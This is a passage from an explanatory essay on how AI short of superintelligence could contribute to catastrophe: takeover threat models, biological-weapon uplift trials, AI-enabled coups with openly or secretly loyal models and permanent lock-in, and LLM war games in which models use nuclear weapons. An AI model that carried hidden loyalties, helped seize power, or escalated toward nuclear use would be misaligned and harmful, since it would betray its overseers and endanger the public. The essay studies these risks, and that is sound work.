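But the example leaves out the German army, which had already broken through much of the Dutch defence by the time the bombs fell. An AI system could threaten a city with a weapon, but without soldiers or robots it would depend on people to carry out its orders. Most of the Dutch also expected to survive the occupation, and far fewer people would surrender if they believed it meant extermination. Armies from outside the country ended the occupation after five years, and an AI system would have to defeat or deter every such army.

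The Observatory also objects that the RAND team was trying to guess the plans of a superintelligence, which might use methods nobody has thought of. This objection is reasonable for superintelligence but much weaker for systems that think about as well as people, which would probably rely on dangers that people can also foresee, at least until they had done a lot of research of their own. When one commenter asked for a single concrete method that RAND had missed, he was told that control would make almost any method sufficient.

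The Observatory doesn't dispute the arithmetic about survivors, and it accepts that killing everyone directly is much harder than taking control. It also admits that its account is speculative and could hardly be proved or refuted by calculation. If extinction can only follow a takeover, AI systems would first have to overcome every difficulty of taking over, including the need to act together in secret and avoid being switched off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that year's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

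An AI system that already had permanent control would have little to fear from people, so it would not have to kill them in self-defence. It might still have a use for the land and energy they used, or simply fail to keep them alive. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, so the Observatory's argument matters less for whether AI poses an existential risk than for whether that risk includes extinction. The argument shows that the obstacles RAND describes would not protect humanity once it had been defeated, but not that human-level systems could defeat us.

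### When a person supplies the goal

If a person uses AI to make a weapon, the AI doesn't need goals of its own. The person can also buy equipment, sign for deliveries and work in a laboratory. This removes several of the obstacles RAND identified, which is why many researchers worry about biological misuse long before they worry about AI turning against people on its own.

Few people want to kill everyone, and those who do have usually lacked the ability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and apocalyptic beliefs. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed to cause mass casualties, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Amodei worries that AI could give a disturbed loner the ability of a trained virologist, who would normally have no wish to cause mass deaths. Researchers call such help "uplift", meaning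 how much more a person can do with AI than without it.

Language models give people a large uplift on written and computer-based biology tasks. In a post published by METR, an organiser of a laboratory trial recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices without access on computer-based biology tasks, none of which required laboratory work.

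*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized laboratory trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them had internet access, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading language models with the developers' biological safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff provided the laboratory and materials but no technical instruction, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

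Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI users did better at growing cells (69% versus 55%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

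The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its main result is weak evidence against a modest benefit. It is better evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models had already turned ordinary students into competent virologists.

The participants had trouble getting good help from the models, which often gave them incorrect DNA sequences that a beginner could not easily recognise as wrong. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than a correct written description.

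The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. When asked to forecast a repeat of the trial, respondents expected only 7% of AI users to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

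These forecasts may be too low, because the models have changed a great deal. GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks of the trial, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### What developers now say

Developers have become more concerned about biological weapons since the trial. In June 2025, OpenAI still placed o3 below its "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully assist "novice actors with basic relevant training" (quoted in BGR). Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach it. OpenAI's head of safety systems distinguished this from creating completely new biological threats, which he did not think was possible yet. A month later, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help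 a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, and then deploy them. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card treated that model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A month later, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.

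These statements don't necessarily contradict the trial. Anthropic was judging models about a year newer than those in the trial, and it may treat a model as dangerous before having proof that novices would succeed with the model's help. A company also has reasons to overstate or understate the danger, since a dangerous model sounds impressive to investors but attracts regulation. Outsiders can't easily check the company's judgement, because publishing the most convincing tests might help an attacker.

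Anthropic's concern about well-resourced actors fits the argument of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that AI helps experts before it helps novices, and that help for experts matters more for existential risk. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and already knows how to do the physical work. In a test for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, biologists with doctorates who had access to AI wrote better plans for virology and catastrophic biological scenarios than biologists with only the internet, scoring 0.64 against 0.37 out of 1. But none of the plans was fully workable, and nobody tried to carry them out. No public laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts.

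### From a design to a weapon

A design that looks dangerous on a computer may not work in a living organism, and turning a small sample into a weapon takes further work. The RAND team lists acquiring, designing, processing, weaponising and deploying a pathogen as separate steps. Hong and colleagues tested only parts of this process. They supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a finished project, so someone who completed all their core tasks would still be a long way from a weapon.

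Researchers who doubt that AI will make biological weapons easy emphasise "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people acquire by doing the work and watching others do it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo struggled because this knowledge was hard to transfer, even with money and written instructions. The trial gives the doubters some support, but it also counts against the simplest version of their view, because more than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

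The barrier may not last. A model that watches through a camera could correct a beginner's technique, an automated laboratory could do some of the work, and attackers could recruit skilled people. Each of these would make mass death easier to cause but would do little to help a disease reach every community.

Almost all of the evidence on misuse is about mass death rather than extinction. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that in 2028 a disease outbreak of human origin, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cost a trillion dollars. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of the trial. They thought it would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would have to be about 80,000 times as deadly to kill everyone.

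The probability of extinction is therefore much smaller than the probability of an attack, though nobody knows by how much. If one in a thousand outbreaks of the kind Parry and colleagues describe ended humanity, a 0.2% annual risk of such an outbreak would add 0.0002% a year to the risk of extinction. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented. The true figure might be far lower, because most outbreaks above the threshold would be far too small to cause extinction. It might also rise if AI made it possible to create diseases much more lethal than natural ones.

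This is why the difference between Anthropic's two thresholds matters. Known diseases have killed enormous numbers of people but have always left survivors. Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and the Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe. A model that only helped people make known weapons could contribute to a catastrophe on that scale, but extinction would probably require something new and a way to reach every isolated community. The well-resourced groups that Anthropic worries about most are the least likely to want such a weapon, because they could not expect to survive it.

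## Could a small group use them to take power permanently?

Far more people want to rule a country than want to kill everyone in it, but nobody can rule without other people's cooperation. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag legislators out of the building. The troops held back, and within three hours the legislators had voted to end martial law.

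Anyone who seizes power also needs officials and workers. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin on behalf of Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, and the German government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

Obedient AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse, even if it did that work no better than they do. Guarding a building, reading intercepted messages and processing tax returns are ordinary jobs. A machine that did them about as well as a person, and never refused an order, would be extremely useful to a ruler. The ruler also wouldn't need a superintelligence to outwit the opposition, because high office already comes with police, money and legal authority.

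Some of this work is physical, and robots are still much less capable than soldiers and riot police. Once robots are good enough, their cost may not protect people for long. One rough 2025 estimate put the cost of running a humanoid robot at $18 an hour, falling below $1 with mass production. At those rates, 100,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year at first and less than $1 billion later.

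### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three things that could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, so its conclusions may not apply to weaker systems.

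Of the ways a small group could use AI to take power, building systems openly loyal to one leader applies best to AI short of superintelligence. A head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military machines obey the head of state can sound proper. A better rule is also hard to write, because engineers would have to decide what a machine should do when the president and the supreme court disagree about what is legal, or when it lacks the information to judge. At present, human operators are responsible for keeping military AI within the law. If an army removed the operators, it would also remove the people who could refuse orders, and in a crisis it might do so before anyone had decided what the machines should do in such cases.

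An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. The head of an AI company might order obedient AI staff to train the next generation of models this way, without any human engineer knowing. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until an army bought a later model that had it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until they encounter a trigger. But Forethought describes today's deception as basic and easy to discover, and thinks it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. The plot becomes much more plausible if the conspirators have better AI than the auditors.

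Exclusive access to the best AI systems is the mechanism that depends most on superhuman ability. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly accelerated research, a few months' lead could become an enormous advantage in hacking or weapons design, and a chief executive or president might keep the best systems for a small circle. With human-level systems, the lead would matter less, since opponents could hire people of the same ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by people as a separate danger from takeover by AI. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

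### A president with automated police

Suppose a president governs a democracy of 50 million people and has begun to automate its police.

1. After months of riots, the government buys 20,000 drones and ground robots. Their software must obey both the law and the president, but the contract doesn't specify which comes first.
2. Human officers retire, and the government doesn't replace them. Ministries adopt similar software to check payments and enforce regulations. The president uses it to investigate opponents for minor offences that officials never had time to pursue.
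3. The president loses an election and alleges fraud. An AI system drafts an emergency decree that looks lawful enough for the machines to accept. They surround the parliament, the supreme court and the main broadcasters.
4. The army still consists mostly of people. Each general has to guess what the others will do, and the president's staff flood military channels with false reports that most units support the decree. The generals wait.
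5. Workers go on strike, as they did against Kapp. Software continues to collect taxes, pay suppliers and run much of the electricity grid, so the strike does less damage.
6. The president dismisses the ministers and officers who helped, because machines can now do their jobs.

A machine as capable as a good lawyer or police officer could do everything this plan requires. The plan could still fail, because a human army would probably defeat 20,000 police robots if it chose to fight, and a long strike would matter if only people could repair the power lines. But Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Yoon's soldiers had the chance to hold back, whereas robots governed by a badly written contract might not.

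The contract is also the easiest part to change in advance. A government could put small groups of machines under different officers, require several people to approve any large operation, and buy from competing suppliers. It could forbid the machines to fire on citizens and install an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. A determined president might remove some of these protections, but they would still help against the many leaders who would seize power only if given an easy opportunity.

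### What would make it permanent

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and none was an existential catastrophe. Each changed the government of only one country, and most of the new rulers eventually lost power. A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could undo the result and it determined the future of all or nearly all of humanity.

Permanence is a very demanding standard. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the figure rises to about 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would have to keep the annual risk below roughly one in 1.4 million.

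Karnofsky relied on the idea of lock-in for his claim that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is much more thorough. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They have roughly human-level AI in mind and don't think superintelligence matters to the argument. They make no claim about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

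To hold power permanently, a small group would first have to preserve its founders' wishes. Laws and scriptures leave out most of what their writers thought, but an AI system could study the founders in detail and then judge cases they never imagined. Computers can also copy data almost perfectly. If each stored copy of an item had an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies would fail about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%.

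The institution would then need AI staff that stayed loyal. Systems that learn from experience might gradually develop different goals, so the institution could reset them often, have them check one another, and restart an untouched early version to decide the hardest cases. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares restarting the early version to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. An institution that feared change enough could also ban new technology and even new philosophy.

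Finally, it would have to defeat its enemies. Loyal AI systems could outnumber everyone else and watch for weapons of mass destruction, rival organisations and attempts to escape into space. The cost of watching everybody would be a serious obstacle at first. Forethought puts the 2022 price of computing power probably comparable to a human brain's at about $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would bring this down to about $7 trillion. The price has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and a regime might not have to watch everybody.

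### Rivals, factions and faults

The argument for lock-in assumes an institution with no military or economic equal, and seizing one country doesn't put a president in that position. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states destroyed it. But foreign armies rarely remove dictators. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and foreign intervention removed only about one in twenty of them. A nuclear-armed regime would be even harder to invade.

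Rivals might do more damage by forcing the regime to keep changing. Finnveden and his co-authors expect the alignment problem to be easier for a dominant institution, because it can use slow, heavily tested AI and ban anything better. A regime with competitors would fall behind if it did this, so it would have to keep adopting new systems, any of which might be disloyal. It could escape this problem only by conquering or outgrowing everyone else. The coup report suggests that very rapid AI progress could give the leading country enough power to do so, but this depends on an intelligence explosion or something close to one. Rival states also wouldn't do much to prevent permanent rule if they had all become dictatorships of the same kind. Several regimes that could not defeat each other, and that their own people could not remove, might together lock in humanity's future without a world government.

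Factional conflict has been far more dangerous to dictators than invasion. In Svolik's data, coups by insiders removed about two thirds of the 303 leaders. Obedient machines would reduce this threat more than any other, but the plotters would still face it at the start. If five people plan a coup and the machines will obey only one of them, the other four have good reason to refuse, since they will be dispensable afterwards. If the machines obey all five, the group needs a way to settle disputes about which orders to give.

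The ruler's death would be another opportunity for change, unless medicine could prevent ageing or machines kept enforcing the dead ruler's wishes. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. This is presumably because most dictators lose power before they die of old age. Ageing would matter much more if loyal machines prevented coups.

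Technical failure is harder to rule out. Redundant data centres protect against earthquakes but not against a design flaw they all share, or a hacker who finds it. The authors name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since a single attack might do more damage where power is centralised. They say they can't identify every way a learning system's goals might drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid. That is a judgement about engineering that doesn't yet exist, since nobody has run even a small AI-based institution for a decade.

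A regime could be a disaster on the largest scale without lasting forever. If it lasted long enough to suppress every alternative, then collapsed because its machines failed, the survivors might lack both the skills and the institutions to recover. Centuries might be long enough for this, and the argument that a regime could last for centuries is much stronger than the argument that one could last forever.

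### Does making AI obedient make misuse more likely?

A coup of this kind needs AI that reliably does what the people controlling it want, which is also what many safety researchers are trying to build. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that developers may therefore face a trade-off, because aligning an AGI so that it doesn't take power for itself might let whoever controls it use it to take power. The paper assumes AGI that is better than people at virtually every cognitive task and powerful enough to dominate humanity, but says the trade-off may also exist for current systems, with less at stake. A president who already controls a state would not need a system powerful enough to dominate humanity.

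Whether alignment raises the risk depends first on whom the system serves. If it serves only its operators, it gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and the operators can use it against other people. If it serves everyone whose interests matter morally, calling it "aligned" no longer implies that its operators can use it this way. But somebody would still have to decide how it should weigh conflicting interests, and that person might favour a friend.

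Whether a small group could use AI to take power permanently also depends on how closely the system follows the people who control it over time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish "static" alignment, where the system's goals match its controllers' current goals, from "dynamic" alignment, where the system's goals keep matching theirs as they change their minds. A usurper's plans change constantly, so dynamic alignment is much more useful for a long plot. Partial alignment could reduce both the danger of people misusing the system and the danger of it turning on them, but it could also produce a system obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still unreliable enough to turn on the person who gave it.

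The last condition is access to the model. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with a clever prompt. Changing its behaviour by further training requires more access, though a small amount of training can remove its safeguards. Altering its internal workings usually requires possession of the model itself. Company insiders therefore have the most power to redirect it. The same training methods can instil good or bad goals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes training a model on feedback from another model that applies written principles, acknowledges that this method could make harmful systems easier to train.

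The trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing coups holds for AI that obeys whoever controls it, but much less clearly for AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup. But such a system must sometimes disobey an elected leader who insists that an order is legal, and the system could be wrong. Leaving AI misaligned wouldn't reliably prevent coups either. Forethought points out that a usurper might trust systems that only pretend to be loyal, win power with their help, and then lose it to them.

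## Does military use of autonomous systems create the main risk?

Even if military machines obeyed every order, they could still start a war that no leader wanted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that a focus on superintelligence may leave the more immediate problems of military AI unsolved. Their claim is about urgency. The claim that military use creates the *main* risk is stronger, because it means that armed forces using AI create more of the existential risk from AI short of superintelligence than any other route, such as a takeover by AI systems or an engineered disease. Someone could reject this stronger claim and still think military AI is very dangerous.

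In *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke asked which military uses of AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. Grey and Segerie's threshold is about 800 times higher, at a tenth of humanity. Maas and his co-authors thought autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, were unlikely to reach even the million-death threshold soon. They were much more worried about AI combined with nuclear weapons.

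### Escalation at machine speed

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones and automated missile defences.

1. A drone mistakes a harmless boat for an attacker and fires.
2. The other side's systems fire back within seconds, as their programmers intended.
3. The first side's systems treat this as an attack and strike the launchers.
4. By the time the admirals understand the first shot, ships are burning and each government has evidence that the other attacked it.
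5. The two leaders decide whether to retaliate.

The usual analogy is the flash crash of 2010. According to the American regulators' report, a fund manager used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9% of trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Each program followed its instructions, and the damage came from how the programs reacted to each other.

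The five-second pause helped end the crash because one exchange could stop every trader at once. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards. Two hostile navies have no shared authority that can halt them both, and they can't reverse the sinking of a ship the way exchanges reversed those trades.

But war is slower than trading in some respects. Ships and armies take hours or days to move, and a person must still order the use of nuclear weapons. Machine-speed escalation is most plausible where machines already act within seconds, as in missile defence and cyberattacks. It would become a catastrophe only if it drew in leaders, who have time to think and often hold back. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate, but Iran did not go to war with the United States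 over it.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

In a nuclear crisis, satellites and radars collect signals, software identifies possible missiles, officers judge whether the warning is real, and advisers prepare options for a leader who may have only minutes to choose. AI could take over any of the earlier stages while a person still made the final decision. If the AI made a mistake, the leader would have almost no time to discover it.

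Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The system gave the alert its highest reliability rating, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alert. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have rejected the warning, so historians can't say how close the world came to war.

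Petrov's case doesn't clearly count for or against AI. A modern system that compared the satellite and radar data might have dismissed the alarm faster than he did. But a system trained on simulated attacks might never have encountered this kind of sunlight reflection, and his best reason for doubt concerned American strategy, which no sensor could have detected. Petrov also said that colleagues with purely military training would probably have passed the warning on, so a different officer might have been no safer than a machine.

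AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it isn't used in warning systems. If it helped one country track another's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the second country might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND argued that rivals' beliefs about such technology may matter at least as much as its actual capabilities.

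Armed forces are already bringing AI closer to decisions about nuclear launch. The United States plans to connect all its military services through a command network that uses AI to analyse incoming information faster. Fujimoto and Benz note that the plans include linking nuclear command and communications to this network. AI might then influence what the president hears first, though this doesn't mean it will decide when to launch.

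### Drones as weapons of mass destruction

A soldier with a rifle has to aim at each victim, so the number of people an army can kill depends partly on how many soldiers will fight. Autonomous drones would remove that limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned that cheap armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction if they chose their own targets, because a few people could launch a million of them as easily as a thousand.

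A large state could afford enough drones to kill a million people. If each drone had a 10% chance of killing someone, that would take 10 million drones, costing $5 billion at an assumed $500 each. Ukraine reported making more than two million drones in 2024, though most needed a pilot.

Delivery would be much harder. Small drones have a short range, so the attacker would have to bring millions of them close to their victims, in several regions, before anyone noticed. People could shelter indoors, and defenders could use nets, guns and their own drones. At the same success rate, killing all eight billion people would take ten drones per person, or 80 billion in total. Mass autonomous weapons are therefore a more plausible means of genocide than of extinction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they could leave a city standing and kill only people of a particular age, sex or apparent ethnicity.

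Maas and colleagues judged from the costs and production capacity of the time that such weapons would not soon cause a global catastrophe, and drone production has since grown enormously. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have used drones that can strike independently in only a few cases. The drone factories already exist, and adding the software for independent strikes is probably easier than building them was.

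### Taking people out of decisions

None of these dangers would be as great if a person had time to check each important decision. Armies have reasons to remove that person even when they would prefer not to:

1. An enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or attacks faster than an officer can respond.
2. One side lets its machines act without approval in a narrow task, and they do better.
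3. Its rival does the same to avoid losing.
4. Each side extends the practice to other tasks. Officers still approve some attacks, but they have seconds to decide and rarely disagree with the machine.
5. Neither side can restore human control alone without accepting a disadvantage.

Human approval can become a formality even while it is still required. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews were supposed to supervise the system but had very little time to question its output.

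Still, delegating one task to a machine doesn't always lead to delegation everywhere. Maas and colleagues point out that homing torpedoes date from the Second World War and that dozens of navies have long used guns that automatically destroy incoming missiles. These guns have not caused a war, probably because they do one job close to the ship. Delegation becomes more dangerous when a machine also decides whether an ambiguous movement is an attack or how widely to retaliate.

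Unlike the other three mechanisms, pressure to remove people kills nobody by itself, but it makes each of the others more likely and harder to stop.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play war games to find out how AI would behave in a crisis. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

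Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both players assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

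In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller weapons intended for the battlefield. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

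All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. (Some of the paper's footnotes still describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices.)

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safe. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios.

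The game also rewarded aggression. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. Some instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. A model acting on these instructions would have had good reasons to escalate.

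*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and reached a more reassuring result. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and eight models answered multiple-choice questions about them. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked each version of a question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats of nuclear force were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

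The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's rate is per game and the other study's is per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players each making a choice every turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of such games would include one, which is still only half the rate Payne found. His scoring rules, the different models and the way one escalation led to another probably account for much of the remaining difference.

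The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, they chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others, so a general who asked the same question twice could get a threat of nuclear war the first time and a conventional response the second. Averaged across the models, 31% of recommendations to North Korea involved a nuclear threat or attack, compared with 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies.

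### How would people have played?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested human players, so their studies can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The best direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same scenario. Players first set the rules for using a new AI weapon. They then had to respond to China's reaction after the weapon killed Chinese sailors by mistake.

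GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways, such as being more willing to let the AI weapon select targets, but all three were also more likely to hold fire until fired upon. Payne says this study found the models significantly more aggressive than people, which is a stronger claim than Lamparth and colleagues make. The models also failed to imitate different kinds of people, since telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

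The game had no nuclear option, so it can't settle the most important question, which is whether people and AI models differ in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The Cold War provides some indirect evidence, because American officials often played games about nuclear crises. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records and found that most players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. But they played under different rules from Payne's models, and researchers would need to put people through the same crisis to compare them fairly.

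Even a perfect comparison would not predict what a government would do, partly because a model may treat a war game as fiction. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear attack, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A real adviser would also have access to intelligence reports, allies and a telephone line to the enemy.

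These experiments can show that a particular model is unreliable. If a deadline, a rephrased question or a second attempt can change its advice about nuclear weapons, an army shouldn't depend on that advice. But the experiments can't measure how likely a nuclear war is, because that also depends on whether anyone would ask a model for advice and follow it.

### Is it the main risk?

One objection is that nuclear war would probably leave billions of survivors. Defenders of the claim can reply that a war might cause irreversible collapse without killing everyone, or make other disasters more likely, for example by leading governments to deploy untested AI. Both are possible, but each adds an uncertain step to the argument. Anyone who calls this the main risk needs a reason to think that nuclear war would often end in one of these ways, or that every other route is even less likely.

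A second objection is that governments want control over their own weapons, which might otherwise attack the wrong country or be launched by someone else. But governments also want their weapons to work after an enemy has cut communications or killed the leadership, and they have given up some control to ensure this. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automated system that could pass on a launch order if an attack had destroyed the leadership, though it reportedly still needed a few officers to act. The desire for control makes full automation of nuclear weapons unlikely, but it is a weaker safeguard for drones because a commander can accept losing some of them.

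AI might also reduce mistakes. People get tired and frightened, and they cause false alarms. In November 1979, American warning screens displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. An AI system that checked several independent sources might catch errors like this.

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checked for missiles once a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, or about once every two years. If the chance of a real attack were one in a thousand each year, there would be more than 500 false alarms for every attack. A system ten times as accurate would still produce more than 50. Better technology would help only if officers continued to assume that an alarm was probably false, and a system that seldom made mistakes would give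 them little practice in doubting it. AI seems more likely to reduce errors when it gives people more evidence than when it leaves them less time to decide.

Military use may well be the most likely way that AI short of superintelligence could contribute to a global catastrophe within a few years. The weapons already exist, and a catastrophe would not require AI systems to rebel, conspire or escape. The case that military use is the main *existential* risk is much weaker, because none of the four mechanisms leads directly to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

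### Restraint in late 2026

The clearest limit concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should retain control over the decision to use them. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have now made some commitment of this kind. These commitments cover the decision to launch, but not necessarily the warnings and advice that lead to it.

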